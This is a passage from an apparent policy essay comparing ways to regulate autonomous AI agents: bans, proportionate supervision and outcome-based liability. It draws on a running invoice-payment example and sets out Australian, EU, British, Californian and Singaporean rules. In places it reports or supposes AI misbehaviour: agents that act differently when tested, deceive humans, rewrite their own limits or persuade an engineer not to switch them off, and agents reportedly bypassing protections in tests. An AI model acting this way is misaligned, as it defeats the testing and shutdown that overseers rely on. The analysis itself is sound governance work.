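Legislators can avoid deciding whether a system is passive by banning any system that reaches a set level of capability, whether or not it acts alone. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas took this approach in a bill they announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September.

The definition changed between the initial summary and the bill. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covered systems capable of planning and executing the disempowerment of humanity. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill itself has a narrower test, under which a system must beat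 human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

Neither definition mentions autonomy, although Sanders argued for the bill by asking whether people want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control", as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The second part of the definition comes closer to autonomy, because carrying out a plan to disempower humanity would involve acting. But the first part would ban a system that outperformed people in most fields even if a person approved every word it produced. An earlier Senate bill, from 2025, is closer to Aguirre's approach. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, it would set up a programme to examine systems that can run for long periods on their own, perform at or above human level in most fields,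 and might rewrite themselves to get round human control.

The Sanders–Casar bill would also pause work on less capable systems. Stan reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Aguirre cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and he rates the model as general but not strongly autonomous or intelligent. The pause would therefore cover the training of systems that his scheme would put in tier 1.

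Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign. This part of the bill overlaps with Mitchell and colleagues' concern about agents that rewrite their own limits, and it comes closer to regulating autonomy than the main definition does.

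Under the bill, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Cappelletti reported in September that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it once a new Congress sits in January 2027. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach", according to Roll Call.

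### Agents whose safety nobody can test

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should not permit sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, because developers cannot test whether such agents are safe. An agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over. To make a test realistic enough to fool the agent, testers might have to give it real access to money, computer networks or people, and the test itself could then cause a disaster.

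*AI Agents Should be Regulated* says they would identify the prohibited agents by the computing power used in training, and calls this measure insufficient and possibly misleading for agents that reason and plan while they run. Aguirre's separate cap on operations per second partly answers that criticism, but neither cap accounts for better algorithms. He cites a study which found that the computation needed to reach the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If general systems improved at that rate, a model that needed 10²⁷ operations this year would need 4 × 10²⁶ next year and would fall below the training cap. He accepts that governments might have to keep lowering the cap.

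Russell endorsed Aguirre's essay, Keep the Future Human, on the essay's website, and the two proposals have much the same aim. But the argument about testing is a problem for Aguirre's safe harbour. If a capable agent can behave differently when tested, a safety case that relies on its test results proves little, so the developer needs other evidence.

The Future of Life Institute version of the tiers required a mathematical proof that a tier 3 system would remain controllable and never resist being turned off. Aguirre asks instead for a guaranteed limit on risk. He wrote in 2025 that researchers could already prove simple properties of quite short programs, and he expected AI to extend this to more complex ones. Even with better proof software, someone would still have to specify the right property to prove. An agent might leave its off-switch untouched but persuade an engineer not to press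 it, and a proof would cover that only if someone had defined persuasion mathematically.

### A reversed burden of proof

Aguirre's proposal comes close to a supervision condition because it includes a safe harbour for controllable systems. Suppose two systems have the same capability and generality, but one waits for a person's approval at each step while the other acts alone under strong controls. The first system's developer might claim a safe harbour because the system is passive, and the second's because the system is controllable. If both claims succeeded, both developers would face the same fault-based liability, so the second system's autonomy would no longer increase its developer's liability.

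Aguirre's rule differs from an ordinary supervision condition when the evidence is unclear. Auditors might be unable to tell, for example, whether an off-switch would work against an agent that tried to keep running. A regulator who wanted to fine the developer for poor supervision would normally have to show that the switch was inadequate, so the doubt would protect the developer. Under Aguirre's rule, the developer has to show that the system is controllable, so the same doubt would leave it strictly liable. Manheim and Homewood also want developers or users to justify their supervision, but Aguirre sets a higher standard. A guarantee must include "a number characterizing the probability of something happening" and a reason to believe the number. A diligent reviewer and a working off-switch would not meet that standard without evidence of how often they fail.

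Other dangerous industries already work this way. The Future of Life Institute points out that an American nuclear plant needs an approved study that puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. Developers also know far more about their systems than regulators or victims do. Aguirre adds that society can wait for safe AGI and still enjoy most of the benefits, whereas a mistake could be permanent. He accepts that slower medical progress would be "a real cost".

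The nuclear comparison is imperfect because engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, whereas a new and highly capable agent has no comparable record. Its past good behaviour may be weak evidence of what it would do with more power, and unlike a pump, it might behave better during an inspection. Regulators might therefore be unable to approve any such agent without accepting a poorly supported estimate of its risk.

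If no developer could meet the standard, the rule would in effect restrict autonomy itself. Aguirre would probably not mind, since he hopes the liability will keep companies from building full AGI until they can control it. That result is defensible for systems whose first serious failure could be irreversible, but much harder to defend for an invoice agent, because the company can measure its errors and recover some of the lost money, and a regulator can inspect the payment records.

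## The case for penalising only autonomy without proportionate supervision

Supporters of a supervision condition see no reason for the law to treat a payment released by a system like the invoice agent differently from one released by a person. In their view, errors do most of their damage when nobody catches them in time. A clerk who misreads an account number causes the same loss as an agent that does, and a one-day hold on payments to new accounts would give the company a chance to stop either payment.

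Suppose one company lets its AI agent make payments without approval, but runs a monitor that can freeze transfers and tests that monitor every month. At a second company, a clerk approves all of the agent's payments without reading them. Restricting autonomy penalises only the first company, while requiring proportionate supervision penalises only the second. The supervision requirement also gives the first company a reason to keep improving its monitor, because better supervision lets it give the agent more work.

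Cihon made an early version of this case in 2024, pointing to existing laws on AI, liability, consumer protection and cyber crime. These laws might steer developers towards agents that people can oversee. For example, if courts treat leaving an agent unsupervised as carelessness under liability law, companies will want agents with readable logs and a working off-switch, and developers will have a reason to build them.

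*Beyond Automation* (2025) recommends checkpoints, audit trails and escalation procedures for agents that run long tasks alone, because errors can compound over many steps. But *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that reviewers do worse work when requests come too often or under time pressure. A law that required approval of every payment could therefore worsen the checks on the few payments that matter.

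The case depends on whether supervision catches enough errors, which is a factual question. It also does not answer the objection to a machine deciding whom to kill, since that objection is not about errors.

### Oversight duties in the EU AI Act

The best-known supervision condition is Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Under Article 14(3), the oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build them into the product, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or both.

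The article also sets out what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. In the hiring example, a recruiter must be able to understand the software's limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its rankings correctly. The recruiter must also be able to ignore or reverse a ranking, and to stop the system safely. The provider must help the recruiter stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

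Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use such systems. Its text appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. An employer using the hiring software must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer that assigned oversight to a trainee with no power to overrule the software would break the rule even if every ranking was fair.

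None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Data Protection Report (2026) confirms that the delay covers deployers as well as providers. Until December 2027, an employer who runs hiring software without this oversight breaches neither article, though data protection law already limits some fully automated decisions.

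A system already on the market when the duties start will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore lawfully keep using an old, poorly supervised product while a competitor that bought a new one had to supervise it properly.

The Act also burdens autonomy more directly. Article 7 requires the European Commission, before it adds a use to the high-risk list, to consider factors including how far the system acts autonomously and whether a person can override it. A high-risk label brings duties on data quality, documentation and assessment as well as oversight, and good supervision does not remove them. Some systems that only do preparatory work for a person's decision are exempt. Article 14, which covers oversight, also restricts autonomy in remote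 biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. It generally forbids anyone to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The invoice agent falls outside these rules because paying suppliers is not on the list of high-risk uses. The EU requires supervision for a set of sensitive uses, not for autonomous agents in general.

### Supervisors for driverless machinery

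The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 2027 and covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless tractor or a warehouse truck that works without constant operator input. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", which lets a person watch it remotely, receive alerts and give it a few commands.

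Through the supervisory function, the supervisor can start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, but cannot drive it. Before giving any of these commands, the supervisor must be able to see the area where the machine works, directly or through a camera. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing and warn of present or approaching danger. It must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

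This is close to a pure supervision condition. The supervisor need not approve each turn of the tractor or watch it continuously, but the tractor cannot work without the connection. Because the manufacturer builds the condition into the machine, an inspector can test it by switching the function off, though this would reveal less about whether the supervisor was alert.

The Digital Omnibus also changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. The Commission must now write the Act's high-risk requirements, including those on oversight, into the Machinery Regulation, and the new rules must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, says that technical standards for AI in machinery do not exist yet.

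### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, launched in January 2026, deals with office agents more directly than either European law. It is voluntary, so it carries no penalty, but it shows what a supervision condition for agents might contain. Under the framework, organisations should consider whether an agent's actions are reversible when they limit what it can do and access.

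The framework suggests checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and when an agent behaves unusually, for example by opening a database outside its job. Users can also set their own thresholds, such as a price above which the agent must ask before buying. Because people tire of alerts and come to trust the agent too much, organisations should train their reviewers and check regularly that oversight still works.

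The framework gives payments as an example of an irreversible action. Applied strictly, it would require a checkpoint before the agent paid any invoice, which would leave the agent little autonomy. Yet many mistaken payments are partly recoverable, and a €20 error hardly justifies the same attention as a €200,000 one. A legislator turning the framework into binding law would have to set the amount above which a person must approve a payment.

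### Australia's "failure to prevent" proposal

The Australian government is considering a criminal version of the supervision condition. After an OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal, the government commissioned a review and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026. Under Recommendation 8, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), officials would consider an offence for a company responsible for developing an AI model that engages in harmful conduct. The company would be guilty if it "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

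The government has accepted the recommendations, but this recommendation commits it only to exploring options. It plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that can impose significant penalties. The Queenslander's *Good cop, bad cop* (2026) describes ministers as trying to punish poor safety standards without discouraging investment.

Failure-to-prevent offences already exist for corporate crime. Traditionally, British prosecutors could convict a company only if they showed that someone very senior took part in the crime, which is difficult in a large firm. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 makes a company guilty if an employee or agent pays a bribe to win it business, whether or not its directors knew. The company has a defence if it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Britain extended the approach to tax evasion in 2017 and to fraud in 2025, with a defence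 of "reasonable" procedures. The fraud offence covers only large organisations. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

The defence sets a standard that firms can fail to meet. In 2018 a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a British refurbishment firm with about thirty staff, after its managing director agreed to bribe someone to win contracts. The jury rejected the firm's argument that a small business in an open-plan office did not need elaborate controls and that its general rules on honesty were enough.

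An AI developer relying on such a defence would presumably offer evidence of its testing, its security and its monitoring of agents in use. But the analogy with bribery is incomplete. Bribery is a legally defined crime that an employee commits by paying a bribe. Because an AI model cannot commit a crime under current law, legislators would have to define "harmful conduct" themselves. They would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. In the bribery offences, the company must prove its procedures were adequate, whereas the Australian wording could leave prosecutors to prove that a developer's steps were unreasonable, which would be hard when the developer holds most of the evidence.

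The proposed offence also differs from the European rules in its timing and its target. It would apply only after a model had done something harmful, so a developer with no monitoring would commit no offence until then. It also applies to developers, so a company that bought an invoice agent and switched off the monitor might not be covered. Recommendation 8 includes the option of criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", which would partly fill the gap in timing. If the new legislation required supervision, a developer that ignored the requirement could be prosecuted before anyone was hurt.

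### The invoice agent at three spending limits

Britain's official guidance on the Bribery Act says a company's procedures should be proportionate to the risks it faces and to the nature, scale and complexity of its business. We can apply the same idea to the invoice agent, using invented but plausible numbers.

Suppose the agent sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, and the company recovers half the money. A clerk takes three minutes to check a payment, which costs the company €1.50, and catches four errors in five. For simplicity, assume every payment equals the agent's limit.

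| Limit per payment | Average loss per payment with no check | Loss prevented by checking every payment | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €0.025 | €0.02 | €1.50 |
| €5,000 | €2.50 | €2 | €1.50 |
| €500,000 | €250 | €200 | €1.50 |

With a limit of €50 per payment, checking every payment costs 75 times what it saves. A weekly sample is enough to show whether the error rate has risen. The company still needs an automatic stop that caps total payments, because an agent that settles 400 invoices a minute could lose €20,000 in a minute by repeating one mistake.

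At €5,000, checking every invoice is just worthwhile, but checking selectively is better. Suppose one invoice in twenty comes from a new supplier or has changed bank details, and these invoices contain four-fifths of the errors. If the clerk checks only these, the cost falls to about 8 cents per payment, averaged over all invoices, and the checks still prevent €1.60 of the €2.50 average loss. The agent can pay the other nineteen alone, with a monitor that can freeze transfers.

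If the agent's payment limit is €500,000, a person should check every payment. A second person who caught four-fifths of the errors the first one missed would prevent another €40 of loss for €1.50, so requiring two approvals is also reasonable. Here the supervision condition requires the same thing as an autonomy restriction, but under the supervision condition the company can restore the agent's autonomy by lowering its limit.

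The result depends on how well people check. If a bored clerk catches only one error in ten, each check of a €5,000 payment prevents an average of 25 cents of loss and still costs €1.50. Adding more of the same checks would not make that supervision proportionate.

The table also includes only the company's own losses. If a wrong payment leaves a small supplier unable to pay its staff, the company has too little reason to prevent it, and a regulator should count that harm too. Average losses are a poor guide when one error could bankrupt someone or cause an injury, because no later saving makes up for it. A regulator could reasonably require more supervision in those cases than the table's figures would justify.

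### Earning more autonomy

Proportionate supervision can also change over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which is separate from the government's framework, recommends that developers relax approval requirements when an agent's performance data justify it. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar approach but would keep monitoring and audits in place throughout.

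A company needs a run of about 3,000 payments without an error before it can be fairly confident that an agent's true error rate is below one in 1,000. An agent with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of completing such a run. Reaching 3,000 payments takes eight working days for a company that pays 400 invoices a day, but 125 years for one that makes two €500,000 payments a month.

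An AI system's track record grows fastest on tasks where errors do little harm, and hardly at all on tasks where they do serious harm. A good record on small invoices is some evidence that the system will handle large ones well, but fraudsters put more effort into large ones. The record also becomes weaker evidence when the developer updates the model. A careful rule would require the company to restore some of the checks after a major update and then relax them again.

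### Is the standard too vague?

Critics can fairly object that "proportionate" doesn't tell a firm how much supervision is enough. Manheim and Homewood warn that oversight requirements may write vague or inconsistent ideas of oversight into law. Article 14 has no scale for deciding what is "commensurate" with a given level of autonomy, and a firm that guesses wrong risks a heavy fine. Cautious firms may respond by having people approve everything, which would unintentionally bring back the restriction on autonomy.

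The EU intended technical standards to settle much of this, because a firm that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. They published one standard on quality management for high-risk systems in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

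*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) lists oversight among five areas where agents create difficulties that the EU needs to address. The draft standards of January 2026 only partly dealt with human oversight of agents, according to Adam Leon Smith in *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

Other legal standards are vague too, though. Courts have applied "reasonable care" to drivers, doctors and builders for generations, making the phrase more precise one case at a time. AI firms have few such cases to go by, which is a good reason to begin with warnings and orders to improve, and to keep the largest fines for firms that barely tried. It is also a reason to be cautious about prison sentences, because people should be able to tell in advance what the criminal law forbids.

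Legislators can also combine a general duty with specific minimum requirements, as the Machinery Regulation does. For payment agents, the law could require human confirmation of any change of bank details, a cap on total daily spending, and a stop control that the company tests every month. A safe harbour could protect firms that met the published requirements from fines, unless they knew of a danger the requirements did not cover. The general duty would still apply to unusual systems. This would leave some uncertainty, but so would any threshold of autonomy.

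### Does oversight defeat the purpose of an agent?

People use agents so that they do not have to attend to every step. Data & Society notes that this relative autonomy challenges traditional means of oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes further and argues that the way developers design agents hinders human oversight. If so, a supervision condition may require the attention that people use agents to avoid giving.

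The objection is right that people cannot approve every action once an agent runs long and complex chains of them. The Singapore Consensus accepts this and recommends batch review, live monitoring and AI-assisted oversight alongside approvals at selected points. Palmer argues in *The red flag for AI?* that testing before release, live monitoring and circuit breakers, which automatically halt a misbehaving system, control repeated errors better than requiring a person to approve every decision.

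Developers can also set different levels of autonomy within one agent. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as a setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. The invoice agent could read the inbox and match orders freely, pay known suppliers within its limits, and stop whenever bank details had changed. A clerk would need twenty hours to check all 400 of the day's invoices but only one hour to check the 20 risky ones, so the company would keep most of the saving that led it to buy the agent.

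Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's complaint about design partly supports making proportionate supervision the condition. If developers build agents that are hard to oversee, the law can require them to build agents that are easier to oversee, as Article 14 does for high-risk systems. Deployers can do little about a product whose actions they cannot see, or one that cannot be stopped halfway through a task without leaving a mess, so a condition that applied only to deployers would penalise them for the developer's choices.

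Some tasks require an agent to act before a person can review the action. An agent that defends a computer network, for example, may have to shut down a connection within a fraction of a second. If the company can restore the connection a minute later, automatic limits and prompt review may be proportionate. If the same agent could cut power to a hospital, neither would prevent the harm. The company would then have to remove that ability or leave the decision to a person, even though a person would respond more slowly.

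## The case for judging results and leaving autonomy out of the rule

Every rule described so far requires someone to decide how autonomous a system is or how much supervision it needs. An outcome rule avoids both decisions by judging only the result, so it doesn't penalise autonomy itself or excuse a bad result because the system was autonomous.

### Blaming the machine

British regulators already apply existing law to AI agents. On 30 October 2026 the four members of the DRCF published a joint statement on personal agents. Its message is that existing law still applies, particularly to firms offering agents to consumers (Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). Three weeks earlier an official at one of the four, the data protection regulator (ICO), had said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The ICO was asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the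 UK AI Security Institute about agents that had reportedly bypassed protections during tests, but had not found anyone in breach. It also acknowledged that current ways of training large models make compliance with data protection law technically difficult, so the existing rules may require results that developers cannot yet deliver.

However, the regulators do not want to wait for bad results. In November they wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms bringing agents to market, in a letter published by the DRCF (2026). In a passage that Loosemore quotes, they complained that firms' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open". A pure outcome rule would not require a firm to talk to anyone before launch.

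California has written the principle that autonomy is no excuse into its civil code. Since 1 January 2026, under AB 316, nobody who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can defend a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who proposed the law, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in a statement from her office. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft, described the argument the bill would remove as "a theoretical defense" that was unlikely to succeed anyway.

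The best-known attempt to use that defence was Air Canada's. In 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-price flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) recounts. The committee's staff knew of no defendant who had won with such an argument.

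AB 316 does not impose strict liability. A plaintiff still has to prove the whole case, and the final text, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Legislators added that clarification in September 2025 after business groups complained that courts might exclude such evidence.

The clarification matters a lot for agents. If the invoice agent pays a fraudster, the company cannot argue that the agent chose the account by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the choice. These arguments are nearly the same when the agent is unpredictable. The law firm Baker Botts advises companies to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight, because they will need the records to show reasonable care.

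### When requiring a person causes harm

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, objects to rules that treat autonomy as an offence. She argues in *The Case for Automation Rights* that the law should sometimes require AI where it demonstrably outperforms people, and that citizens should be able to demand it. She sees a paradox in current proposals, because legislators are more likely to insist on human intervention when the stakes are higher, even if evidence suggests that the machine would be safer. She attributes this partly to a preference for the status quo and a distrust of anything artificial.

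Her remedy is to compare AI with the people it would replace, instead of judging it in isolation. A regulator would compare them on accuracy, cost, transparency, how easily errors can be traced, and the effect on rights, among other things.

Most rules about human involvement keep the machine and add a person, so the relevant comparison is often between an agent alone and an agent with a reviewer. Adding a reviewer can increase errors. Suppose, as before, that the invoice agent sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account and a clerk catches four errors in five. Over 100,000 payments, the agent makes 100 errors and the clerk leaves 20 of them uncorrected. But suppose the clerk also wrongly changes the account on one correct payment in 1,000, perhaps after a convincing phone call from a fraudster. That adds about 100 new errors, for a total of 120, which is more than the agent makes alone.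 Review reduces total errors only if the clerk wrongly changes fewer than about one in 1,250 correct payments.

Lobel is right that a rule requiring human involvement can cause harm, and that this harm is easy to overlook because nobody blames the rule for it. Her essay names fields where AI might do better than people, including driving, medical diagnosis and closing pay gaps, but it gives no figures. A duty to automate would also be a rule about autonomy, since it would require autonomy instead of restricting it. A rule that judged only results would let a company with unusually careful clerks keep them.

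### Outcome rules and process rules

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), Reed, Austria and colleagues compare how well outcome rules and process rules work when applied to AI agents. They examine data protection, British financial regulation, the rules for online platforms in Britain and the EU, and the AI Act. Reed is a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, and his co-authors are postgraduate researchers there.

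Data protection law and British financial regulation set outcomes that firms must achieve. For example, a firm must process personal data fairly, and if it fails, the reason in theory does not matter. After the Dutch tax authority's automated scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters, the tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument because an organisation that chooses to deploy such a system and use its output is responsible for the result.

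A process rule lists steps a firm must take, such as testing a system, documenting it and keeping logs. Reed and colleagues treat the AI Act as the clearest example. Article 26, for instance, requires a deployer to ensure that monitoring takes place, but not to guarantee that no harm follows. An inspector can check most of these duties without judging quality, which makes them easy to enforce. But they improve safety only if legislators correctly predicted which steps would prevent harm. Reed and colleagues say the Act covers too much in some respects and too little in others, since a requirement that suits credit scoring may not suit content moderation, and nobody in 2024 anticipated every risk.

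A rule requiring human confirmation of every change of bank details would not stop an agent from paying a forged invoice sent from a verified supplier's hijacked account. An outcome rule would cover that loss even if no one had foreseen the fraud.

### How outcome duties soften into due diligence

In practice, regulators rarely enforce outcome duties so strictly. They publish guidance on how to comply, and often state or imply in their enforcement policies that a firm that followed it will only have to fix the problem for the future. Much of the guidance concerns governance, meaning how a firm identifies risks, controls them and monitors for failure. Good governance cannot remove all risk, so a regulator finds it hard to justify a severe penalty for one isolated failure at a well-run firm. Reed and colleagues conclude that the duty becomes something like "due diligence", which is stricter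 than reasonable care but much less strict than an absolute duty.

A regulator assessing due diligence looks at much the same evidence as one enforcing a supervision condition, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

The softer standard, under which a regulator takes diligence into account, also gives firms a reason not to monitor too closely. Careful monitoring produces evidence that a firm knew about a problem, while a firm that barely monitors can plausibly claim ignorance. That claim may help the firm unless the regulator treats poor monitoring as a failure in itself. Under an absolute duty the claim would make no difference, because the firm would owe the same for a wrong payment whether or not it knew of the fault.

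In July 2026 Reed and colleagues found that British regulators' work on guidance for autonomous AI had not gone beyond research papers and consultations. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has since published its expectations for agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, and that firms must work out which of these activities need its authorisation. Whether they need it depends on what the agent does, because British law already forbids anyone to carry out specified financial activities without authorisation or an exemption.

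### As good as a person

The law often requires reasonable care rather than a fixed outcome. Judges assess that care by asking what they would have done in the defendant's position. They cannot do this for an AI agent, because its decisions do not follow human reasoning.

Reed and colleagues suggest that an AI system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Where objective measures exist, as in the analysis of medical scans, regulators could set minimum scores and raise them as AI improves. Where no such measures exist, experienced practitioners could give evidence about whether a human would have done better, much as doctors now assess other doctors. Reed and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as a diagnostic system slightly worse than the average specialist, which society might accept if specialists were scarce and the system greatly shortened the wait.

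The standard is attractive because it requires nothing that society doesn't already expect of people. It also gives autonomy no special weight, because an agent could act alone if it met the standard and would be in breach if it didn't, even with a clerk approving every payment.

A test that compares an agent's results with a human's needs more detail before a court could use it, starting with which human. An average clerk and a careful one set different standards, and Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the higher one for driving, referring to "careful and competent human drivers". Many tasks also have no agreed measure of success. The invoice company can count wrong payments, but if an agent negotiates a supply contract, two experienced buyers may disagree about whether the terms were good. Expert evidence can identify gross failures there, but it is a poor way to tell whether the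 agent is slightly worse than a person over thousands of deals.

Comparing averages can also hide a difference in how errors are distributed. Suppose 100 companies each have a clerk, and a given type of forged invoice fools one clerk in 100. About one company loses money. If the companies all use the same agent instead, and one type of forgery in 100 fools it, the agent is as good as the clerks on average, but all 100 companies will pay an invoice forged that way. Reed and colleagues themselves warn that agents built on similar models may behave alike, and that in financial markets this could cause sudden movements that threaten the whole system.

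They argue that users accept the risk of an employee going rogue and will have to accept the same risk from AI. But they also say that agents are less predictable than employees. A standard that compares only typical performance would miss that difference, so regulators would also need to compare the worst failures.

### Results that arrive too late

An outcome rule works well for frequent, repairable harm, such as most wrong payments, but much less well when the first failure could be catastrophic. *AB 316* (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025) quotes the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who warns that if governments wait for concrete harm from the most advanced systems, regulation will almost certainly come too late.

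Supporters can reply that legislators can apply an outcome standard before a system goes into use, by requiring its developer to show in tests that its rate of harm is low enough. This answers the objection for common errors but not for rare disasters. Ruling out an error rate of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 error-free payments, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would require about three million error-free trials, and the trials would have to resemble real use.

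Learning from past failures is also harder with agents. When a machine part breaks, engineers can usually find out why and check similar parts elsewhere. Reed and colleagues point out that an agent's response is hard to reproduce and that its explanation may be untrue, so one breach gives little indication of whether the same agent, or a similar one, will repeat it. They conclude that reviewing results afterwards is no longer enough, and that human reviewers should have live access to logs and possibly the authority to suspend a system, with other AI systems doing much of the monitoring. For serious harm, they therefore add something close to a supervision condition to the outcome duty.

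### Responsibility without knowledge or control

Outcome rules usually place responsibility on the firm that uses the agent, but that firm may know little about how the agent works. One company trains the model, another adapts it for handling invoices, and a third connects it to a bank account. The developer knows many of the model's weaknesses but not how customers will use it. The user may never hear about a weakness, because suppliers may keep it confidential or may not have discovered it themselves. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined. For example, a model that readily follows written instructions may be harmless until someone connects it to an inbox where fraudsters can write the instructions.

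One advantage of placing liability on the user is that a company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to demand information and guarantees from its suppliers, or to buy from someone else. Reed and colleagues doubt that ordinary bargaining will achieve this, because suppliers will resist making promises about behaviour they cannot predict. But regulators can strengthen the buyer's position. British financial firms that outsource important functions must ensure that their suppliers disclose material problems, cooperate with the regulator and give access to relevant data and premises. Cloud companies and other suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial firms. The Treasury can also bring a supplier under direct oversight if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system.

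The company that bought the invoice agent would normally have neither protection. Under AB 316 it could at least argue in a California court that the developer was partly at fault, but the developer probably holds the evidence it would need. A victim recovers the money only if a responsible firm can pay.

Reed and colleagues would keep the user primarily responsible and give suppliers duties based on what they know and how far they can prevent harm. This is sensible, but a regulator would then have to examine who knew what and who could have stopped the agent, an inquiry that a simple outcome rule was supposed to avoid.

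Reed and colleagues disclose that Microsoft, a major supplier of AI and cloud services, funded their research. Their main proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft, so the funding is no reason to dismiss it. They also suggest that the law might require the major AI providers to identify risks across a whole industry, because regulators may lack the expertise. This suggestion deserves more suspicion, because those providers would be assessing dangers that their own products had helped to create. An outside auditor would need enough access to check their work.

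## How each rule changes what firms do

A rule about AI agents can reduce harm by making firms use agents more carefully or by making them use agents less. This distinction between care and activity comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980), which illustrates it with drivers and pedestrians. Under fault-based liability, a driver who takes reasonable care pays nothing if an accident happens. The driver therefore has a reason to be careful but no reason to drive less, although every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident, and so also gives up trips that are worth less than the harm they cause on average.

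The rules also affect the prices firms charge. If careful taxi drivers owe nothing for accidents, fares do not cover the cost of accidents, so people take too many taxis. Companies would likewise overuse an agent that is cheap only because outsiders bear the cost of its mistakes.

A supervision condition affects how carefully a company runs its agent but not how many tasks the company gives it. A ban stops all autonomous work, even at companies that would have supervised it well. Strict liability affects both the number of tasks and the care taken, including kinds of care that nobody can check from outside. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) points out that a court cannot hold drivers to a standard it cannot observe, such as how often they look in the mirror. A clerk's attention while approving payments is just as hard to observe, but a company that pays for every error has a reason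 to keep the clerk attentive.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that letting an agent do a task alone is worth €8,000 more than having a person do it, after allowing for the person's own mistakes. A mistake by the agent costs €1 million, which outsiders bear unless the law makes the company pay. An unsupervised agent makes a mistake 1% of the time. Real supervision reduces this to 0.2%, but token supervision only to 0.9%.

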